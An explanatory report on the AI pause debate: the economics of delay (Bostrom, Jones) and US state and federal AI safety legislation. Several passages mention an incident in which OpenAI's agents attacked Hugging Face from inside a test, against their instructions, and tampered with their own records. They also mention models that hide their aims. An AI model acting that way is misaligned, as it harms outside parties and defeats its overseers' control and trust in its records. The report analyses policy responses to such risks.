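Some of the sharpest critics of the 2023 pause letter distrusted the AI companies as much as its signatories did. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds and ignored what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking other people's writing and art as training data, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability.

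The letter did mention present harms such as propaganda and lost jobs, and it asked for outside audits, labels on synthetic media and liability for damage, all of which would help people whom AI is hurting now. The claim about attention can also be tested by experiment. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

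The experiments do not fully answer the critics, because a legislature does not have time to address everything the public worries about. Still, the European Union put rules against discrimination and against loss of control into the same AI Act, much of which its legislators negotiated after the letter appeared. So legislators seem able to avoid the distraction, at least where they want both kinds of rules.

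### The price of waiting

An opponent of a pause on economic grounds can accept that AI is dangerous. The objection is that advanced AI might also bring rapid growth, cures and much longer lives, and that some people it could have helped would die or stay poor during a pause. Amodei predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into five to ten. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread alarm about AI, has since made the most careful version of this argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have a risky operation. He rejects the familiar comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He argues that going without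 superintelligence is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day.

By the usual break-even test, waiting is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy, exceeds the benefits forgone by waiting.

About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If we count only the lives of people alive now, and assume that AI would end all death the moment it arrived, a year's delay would lead to 0.75% as many deaths as a catastrophe that killed everyone. The delay would therefore break even if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points. The exact figure is a little lower, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway.

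| Chance of catastrophe without the delay | Fall needed from one year's delay | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 points | 75% |
| 5% | 0.72 points | 14% |
| 10% | 0.68 points | 7% |
| 25% | 0.57 points | 2% |

The last column explains much of the disagreement over a pause. Someone who accepts the median AI researcher's 2023 estimate of a 5% risk should want a pause only if a year of work would remove at least about a seventh of that risk. Someone who accepts 25%, the median among leaders in AI safety, should want one even if the year would reduce the risk only slightly.

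These thresholds are too high, since no medicine would abolish accidents, murder and every disease. They would be lower still if specialised AI, which ControlAI explicitly wants to keep, could find many of the same cures during a pause. Slow clinical trials do not lower them, because even if every treatment takes ten years to reach patients, a year's delay at the start still moves each one back by a year.

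Counting lives also gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at five. That is reasonable if AI would give both people the same long future. Otherwise, most of those who die while waiting would lose only a few years, whereas the average person would lose about 40 in a catastrophe.

### How much risk growth can justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied the other half of the objection, the wealth lost through delay. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) begins with a society that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use adds 10% to everyone's consumption and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones stresses that the risk figure is made up.

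The society should keep developing AI until a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. An American values a year of life at about $250,000 and consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is roughly six. It rises as people grow richer, because they value an extra dollar less relative to staying alive.

How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and in Jones's model even infinite wealth could raise it only a sixth above the present American level.

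At γ = 1, the society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society should never start at either value of γ, because a year of life is already worth more than five years' consumption.

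Jones then replaces the annual risk with a single gamble, taken when society adopts AI, and calculates the largest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. In the last column of the table, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature of utility (γ) | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and lives double |
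|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies only a small gamble, however great the wealth. Longer lives justify a far larger one, because in this model extra years of life do not lose value as extra dollars do. Jones finds the results at γ = 1 unappealing, because they imply that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, and many economists prefer a higher value. The strongest economic argument for haste is therefore that AI could improve medicine and lengthen lives.

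Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so his percentages don't measure the loss from a pause, but his assumptions imply an estimate of it. If growth of 10% began a year late, total well-being over time would fall by about 0.7% at γ = 1 and about 0.2% at γ = 2. If the delay did no other harm, it would break even by reducing risk by about 0.7 or 0.2 percentage points, respectively. That is no more than the reduction needed to make up for the lives lost through delay.

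The burden of delay would fall unevenly. Jones points out that poor people gain more well-being from extra consumption, so they have more reason than the rich to accept the risks of AI. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick cannot wait for AI to become safer. Prince Harry, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, has more to lose from a catastrophe and less to lose from delay than an elderly farmer in a poor country. These differences are one reason why the Statement's condition of public support matters, and why a poll of Americans cannot show that it has been met worldwide.

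### Bostrom's timetable

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everybody's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Launching it would then lengthen the average life unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

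In Bostrom's next model, which covers delays of any length, safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year, while people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year's fall in risk saves more people than die that year. The table shows the best delay under these assumptions.

| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
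|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. A short delay is enough if research is very fast, and waiting achieves little if research is very slow.

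Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it implies more than three times as many deaths in the first year as really occur, because most people now alive are still young. Using 0.75% in the same formula raises the best delay from eight months to about 11 years, if the initial risk is 20% and yearly progress is 10%. The true best delay is slightly shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. At an initial risk of 5%, the best choice is still to launch at once. Bostrom's preference for short delays therefore depends heavily on a simplification, at least at the levels of risk that many supporters of a pause estimate.

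In that same case, valuing each year 3% less than the one before lengthens Bostrom's best delay from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, his best delay is zero.

His main practical advice concerns when to pause. He expects safety research to go fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. Research reduces the risk at a rate of 5% a year until AGI arrives, 70% a year for the next few months, 25% a year for the year after that, and slowly from then on. The best plan in this scenario is to release AGI about nine months after building it. If society could also choose when AGI arrived, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then wait 1.3 years before releasing it, an approach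 Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This reverses the order that the letter-writers want. The rates are guesses, since nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The plan also requires a company to stop just when its product is most valuable and its rivals are close behind. Bostrom concedes that the leader's advantage is only a few months and that fierce competition leaves less room for such a pause. Somebody would have to create a way to enforce the pause beforehand, which is what the campaigners are trying to do. Bostrom assumes, too, that developers can safely hold and study the system before they release it, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

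The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One online commenter objected that the paper's model allows for only two outcomes, long life or death, and leaves out a world in which a few people use AI to dominate everybody else permanently. That possibility strengthens the argument for waiting, provided the time is used to prevent it.

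### People not yet born

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting standard. Including future generations greatly increases the loss from a catastrophe but adds little to the loss from a short delay. If humanity could last another million years, a one-year delay would take away about a millionth of that future. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

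On this view the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that danger against the risk from AI. If the danger from other causes were 0.1% a year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, compared with 0.75 if only people alive today counted. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept. Once further research reduces the risk from AI more slowly than other dangers accumulate, waiting longer makes survival less likely.

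Jones's result seems to contradict this. When AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the risk worth taking, eventually to zero. But when AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises that risk to about 91%, because every later generation lives longer and the population grows larger. This is an objection to a permanent ban but not to a pause, because future people would lose those longer lives only if nobody ever built AI. They would still have them if it were built a few years late.

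Ethicists have long disputed whether people who may never exist should count, but the answer for policy depends less on this dispute than one might expect. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected in the discussion of Bostrom's paper that living people want their children to flourish and do not want the world to end, and that a sum of life-years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who need the cures soonest. That offsets the concern for children, but not the wish for humanity to continue. The strength of this wish is uncertain. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. They did so more often when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences.

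### What a pause would have to achieve

A pause has drawbacks whether or not it makes anybody safer, so its supporters need to explain what people would do with the time. The 2023 pause letter proposed using it to develop shared safety rules. Companies wrote some rules without pausing. In July 2023 seven of them promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and in September Anthropic published its first policy tying safeguards to its models' capabilities. But the companies wrote these rules themselves and could weaken them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. A pause might have given governments time to make such rules binding, but they might not have used it.

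Researchers could learn more about existing models during a halt, but it is unclear how much that would reduce the danger from later ones, which may work differently and hide their aims better. Bostrom also warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving while training stopped, capabilities could jump when it resumed, and society would have had no practice with the stages in between. He adds that a pause called too early may come to look pointless, which would make people less willing to accept one later. Anyone who believed in 2023 that the critical systems were years away therefore had some reason to wait before demanding a pause.

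Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out any safety gained by waiting. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include those gains. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found cases in which the best policy includes a pause.

Spending on safety may reduce some of the same risk without delaying AI. At Jones's value of $10 million for a life, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than US annual output per person. In a follow-up paper listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), he argues that spending more than 1% of national income a year to reduce AI's existential risk can be worthwhile even for people who care nothing about future generations. Spending and delay work best together, because more researchers accomplish more in each year of delay, and extra money achieves less if each new model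 arrives before anyone has finished examining the last one.

A pause that depends on evidence also has an advantage over one that ends on a fixed date. When Bostrom adds periodic safety tests to his eight scenarios, the expected outcome improves in all of them, sometimes because the tests allow an earlier launch and sometimes because they postpone a dangerous one. The tests help even though, in his model, they are crude and cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. This result favours the conditions in the 2025 Statement over the six-month pause in the 2023 letter. But "broad scientific consensus" does not yet specify a test, so a legislator who wanted to apply it would have to decide which results count, who runs the tests, and what happens when a developer fails them.

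## American state laws and the fight over federal pre-emption

In February 2024, more than a year before the Statement on Superintelligence, the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. It would have required companies to test their largest models, keep the ability to switch them off, and hold back any that were too dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State AI laws passed since then require much less of companies. Even so, the Trump administration and much of the industry want federal pre-emption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

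### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

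The cost threshold would have narrowed the bill's coverage as chips got cheaper. At $1 per 10¹⁸ operations, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If that price halved, the same run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill, which would then cover only runs above 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The bill would have kept applying only to the biggest spenders, even if cheaper models became as capable as the ones that worried legislators in 2024.

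Before training a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, build the ability to halt training and shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety plan that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish the plan with secrets removed. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72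 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The state's attorney general would have enforced most of the bill in court, although an employee whom a company silenced or punished for reporting dangers could also ask a judge for an injunction. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. In the two-developer game described earlier, a penalty had to exceed a quarter of the prize before slowing became the better choice whatever the rival did. For a company that expects to earn billions, these fines would fall far short of that. Injunctions were the more serious threat, because the attorney general could have asked a judge to block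 a release or to stop training that had begun without the required safeguards.

SB 1047 would therefore have given California a real but limited power to stop a model. A company could still have trained and tested a model that it could not lawfully release. The ban on release would not have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, but the duties that applied before release might have. If that model was above the thresholds, OpenAI would have needed a shutdown capability and a safety plan before training it, and would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours.

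### Who fought over the bill, and why Newsom refused it

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported SB 1047, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Anthropic moved from criticism to lukewarm support after legislators amended the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with the researchers Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it.

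The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill on 29 September. First, he argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, he objected that its standards did not depend on where people used a model, so strict rules would apply to a large system's most basic functions but not to a small system making critical decisions. He rejected two other arguments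 from opponents, saying that there was a problem to solve and that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's first objection, that the bill missed small models, was to a limit that legislators had added. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, also covered models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, whatever they cost. Critics said this would catch small firms, so legislators replaced it with the $100 million threshold. Newsom's message did not propose a different threshold.

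Later events partly support his view, though. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and put the cost of its final training run at under $6 million. SB 1047 would not have covered it. A dollar threshold that exempts small firms will also exempt some capable models.

Wiener replied that companies building a very powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" because of the veto, Legal Dive reported. He introduced a much milder bill the following year.

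### What the rules cost, and who pays

Opponents of SB 1047 objected to its costs, and they have repeated the argument against nearly every later bill. They say safety rules protect large companies, which can pay lawyers and auditors, from smaller rivals. They also say that developers who publish their models cannot control what strangers do with them, and that most harm comes from particular uses, which the law could punish directly. They add that if every state writes its own rules, companies must satisfy up to 50 sets.

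SB 1047 would have imposed developer duties only on those who spent at least $100 million on one training run, or $10 million on fine-tuning a model that was already covered, so the complaint that it would regulate small firms is weak. The complaint is stronger as a prediction about side effects. Many start-ups build on models that Meta and others give away, and if the bill had made those companies more cautious, the start-ups would have lost free models even though the bill would not have covered them.

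The complaint about open-weight models is therefore more serious. Some critics feared that the shutdown duty would outlaw such models, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The bill avoided this by requiring developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. But it also required them to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and anyone with the parameters can remove a model's safeguards. A company might therefore have been allowed to offer a sufficiently dangerous model through its own servers but not to publish the parameters. Whether that is a defect depends on how dangerous open-weight models become. The bill would probably have changed little for those available in 2024, because it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could get elsewhere.

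The argument for regulating uses is reasonable, since a model that is harmless when it drafts a letter may do harm when it ranks job applicants. The law firm Pillsbury observed that SB 1047 covered large models whatever their potential for harm. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thezvi replied that if developers build a dangerous system, nobody can make its users obey limits on its use, let alone the system itself. The attack on Hugging Face supports him, because no customer had chosen a harmful use and the agents' instructions already forbade what they did.

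Colorado's attempt to regulate uses of AI suggests that this approach is no easier to defend. Its 2024 AI Act put duties on businesses that used AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending, so it covered far more companies than SB 1047 would have. The US Justice Department and xAI sued. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a law that mainly requires notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

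The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this, or about 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on his assumptions about adoption and productivity, and includes very little of what companies spend on following 50 sets of state rules.

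CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of these bills have little to do with frontier AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) lists their subjects as algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, deepfakes, privacy and consumer protection. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example of conflicting requirements that Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave at a panel on 1 December 2026. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. He added that such conflicts burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states.

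That is a fair argument for harmonising rules on children's safety, but it is much less persuasive for frontier AI, where states have largely copied each other. SB 1047, California's later law, a Utah bill and the leading federal bill all use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The remaining differences, such as whether a company has 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident, are small enough that a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere.

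### What the states passed

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, exactly a year after vetoing the first. The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish an assessment with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not ban dangerous releases, impose a shutdown duty or require audits.

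California's SB 53 requires companies to follow the plans they publish, so a company that promised to stop at some level of danger could be fined for carrying on. But a company can rewrite its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. California had no ground under the law to object, because SB 53 lets companies decide what to commit to.

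SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. Loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack injured nobody. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but it is debatable whether the agents' tampering with their own records met that description.

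New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision before it became law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows SB 53, though it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them.

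Illinois followed with SB 315. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the leading federal bill with a Republican colleague. Her staff say it would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill would take over risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which suggests that the Illinois law also deals with disclosure and verification.

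Two other California bills deal with the certifiers and auditors of AI models. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and would give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, by assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill would give anyone the power to stop a model. If the certifiers were lenient, SB 813 could even speed up the race, because a company that expects to pay less for an accident has less reason to avoid one.

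| Measure | What it asks of developers | Can it stop or slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Tests, safety plan, shutdown capability, audits, no unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes, through injunctions and the release ban |
| SB 53, California | Published plan and assessments, incident reports | No, unless a company's own plan commits it to stop |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No, since the amendments removed the release ban |
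| SB 315, Illinois | Apparently disclosure and outside checks | Apparently not |
| SB 813, California (as introduced) | Voluntary certification in return for legal protection | No |
| AB 1405, California | Nothing directly; it regulates auditors | No |

Disclosure may still restrain companies indirectly, by giving journalists, investors and courts evidence to use against them. An independent audit could do more. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the December panel that his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers said legislators first needed to define what an audit would measure.

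The state laws have not visibly slowed AI companies so far. American companies were still releasing new models rapidly in September 2026, months after SB 53 took effect. This counts against the claim that such rules cripple the industry, and equally against any hope that they will restrain the race.

### The attempt to ban state AI laws

The industry and its allies in Washington tried to block state AI laws before the costs of those laws were known. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on such laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate's version, states that regulated AI risked losing federal broadband funds.

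The moratorium threatened so many different laws that it united people who agreed on little else. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors who wanted to keep their states' powers. Child-safety groups feared losing laws on chatbots and deepfakes. Musicians wanted to keep a 2024 Tennessee law that protects singers from AI imitations of their voices. On the populist right, Steve Bannon campaigned against the moratorium as a gift to technology companies. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for children and artists, then abandoned it. She was "instrumental" in defeating the moratorium, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

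On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Senators opposed it less strongly than that margin suggests. It was certain to lose once Blackburn's compromise had collapsed, and even its chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language for the ban and hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Opposition on the right was still strong. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, insisting that states "must retain the right to regulate" AI. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy ignored religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement. The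 defence bill passed without the ban.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it he directed the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband programme's funding. Trump argued that the United States needed a single framework to keep pace with China. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, answered that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He was right that a president cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits and lost funding can discourage a state from passing one.

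The administration also put pressure on its own party. Fiefia's Utah bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate, calling the bill "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber. In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting senator in the Republican primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House on AI regulation evidently did not end his political career, though one primary does not prove that Utah's Republicans want such regulation.

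In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for a law that would override burdensome state laws. The framework also promised to protect children, hold down electricity prices and respect intellectual property. It seemed designed with the coalition that beat the moratorium in mind, since each promise addressed the concerns of a particular group of opponents. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former federal technology official, told the Associated Press that it looked like an attempt to win broader support. Some Democrats rejected it at once because it did little to hold AI companies accountable.

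### From a freeze to a floor

Congress took up the question in earnest that summer. On 4 June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating how companies built AI for three years, but states could still regulate how people used it. In exchange, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and admit licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the audits and the ban on state regulation would expire together unless Congress renewed them.

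House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote in a letter that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get other state laws struck down. Fiefia, who signed the letter, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to the freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

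Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI's part in the attack on Hugging Face became public. Its sponsors say uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would stop states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave other state laws in place, including those that protect children.

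Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would have to submit to checks by private verifiers. The government would license these verifiers and could remove any whose work proved poor. The non-profit Fathom (2026), which promotes this system, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill is stricter than SB 53 because it requires outside checks, but it is less useful than SB 1047 to anyone who wants to hold a model back. Even so, the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest AI regulation yet proposed at the federal level.

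The November elections changed the negotiations over the bill. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan announced that she would turn the bill's pre-emption clause into a floor, so that federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Her outline also adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build its own successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

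A floor solves less of the industry's problem than a freeze, because companies would still have to follow the strictest states' laws. It would also make a law like SB 1047 possible again. A floor therefore appeals to people who want to slow AI development, but gives the industry less reason to support the bill.

Democrats cannot pass the bill alone, because they need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 290 votes in the House, about 30 more than Democrats have. Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, a privacy campaigner on the December panel, expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

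### Blocking a law and writing one

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned AI safety campaigners not to mistake the defeat of the moratorium for a lasting alliance. Leicht points out in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that a ten-year ban threatened the laws each group cared about most, so child-safety groups and trade unions could easily oppose it together. They have much less reason to unite behind a specific proposal. A union that worries about jobs has no particular reason to support a law on catastrophic risk when it could ask for a law on jobs. If a broad bill has to drop a clause to win industry support, Leicht expects the frontier safety clause to go first.

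The record in Congress fits the first half of this argument. Opponents of pre-emption stopped it in July 2025 and again that autumn, but 17 months after the 99–1 vote they still had no federal safety law. The June 2026 draft divided them as Leicht had predicted, with some objecting mainly to losing state laws and others wanting stronger safety rules.

Supporters of pre-emption could not pass a law either. They had the president and both houses of Congress on their side, but obtained only an executive order. Federal laws are hard to pass, whoever proposes them. If a bill needs four separate approvals, from a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, and has an independent 60% chance of getting each, it has only a 13% chance of becoming law. Opponents need to win at only one stage, and different opponents can do so at different stages. Much of the difference between blocking a law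 and passing one comes from these odds, and would remain even if the safety campaigners agreed about everything.

The states provide a better test because they have fewer obstacles. The coalition did write laws there, and in California it even got the strictest of them, SB 1047, through both houses before the governor vetoed it. The laws that governors signed were weak, and Leicht notes that the industry eventually accepted SB 53 without much concern. Campaigners for restraint can therefore get laws passed, but so far only laws that leave the companies free to continue the race.

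Leicht's second prediction has proved less accurate. He expected public attention to favour jobs and children's safety, and thought that neither accidents nor a mass movement would give frontier safety much political weight. Since then, the attack on Hugging Face has made frontier safety a political issue in its own right. The leading federal bill specifically addresses it, and the bill's Democratic author has strengthened the text. These are only drafts, and bargaining with Republicans could still remove the additions.

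Leicht advised making a deal in late 2025, before AI became a partisan issue, that would trade some pre-emption for narrow but strong federal safety rules. Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House, had proposed a version that would have made SB 53 national law, and Leicht wanted to add some testing before release. In January, Leicht (2026) conceded in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that Democrats could expect better terms if they waited. He predicted deadlock until the midterm elections, then a short opening before the presidential primaries. Both the deadlock and the better terms came, but waiting left the United States without a federal safety law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it still had none in December.

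## Street protest, and the case against building a mass movement

While legislators fought over state laws, campaigners protested at AI companies' offices. Their biggest protests have drawn a few hundred people each, but the organisers hope to build a movement large enough to make politicians act. Some people who share their fear of advanced AI think such a movement would do more harm than good.

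### Four groups

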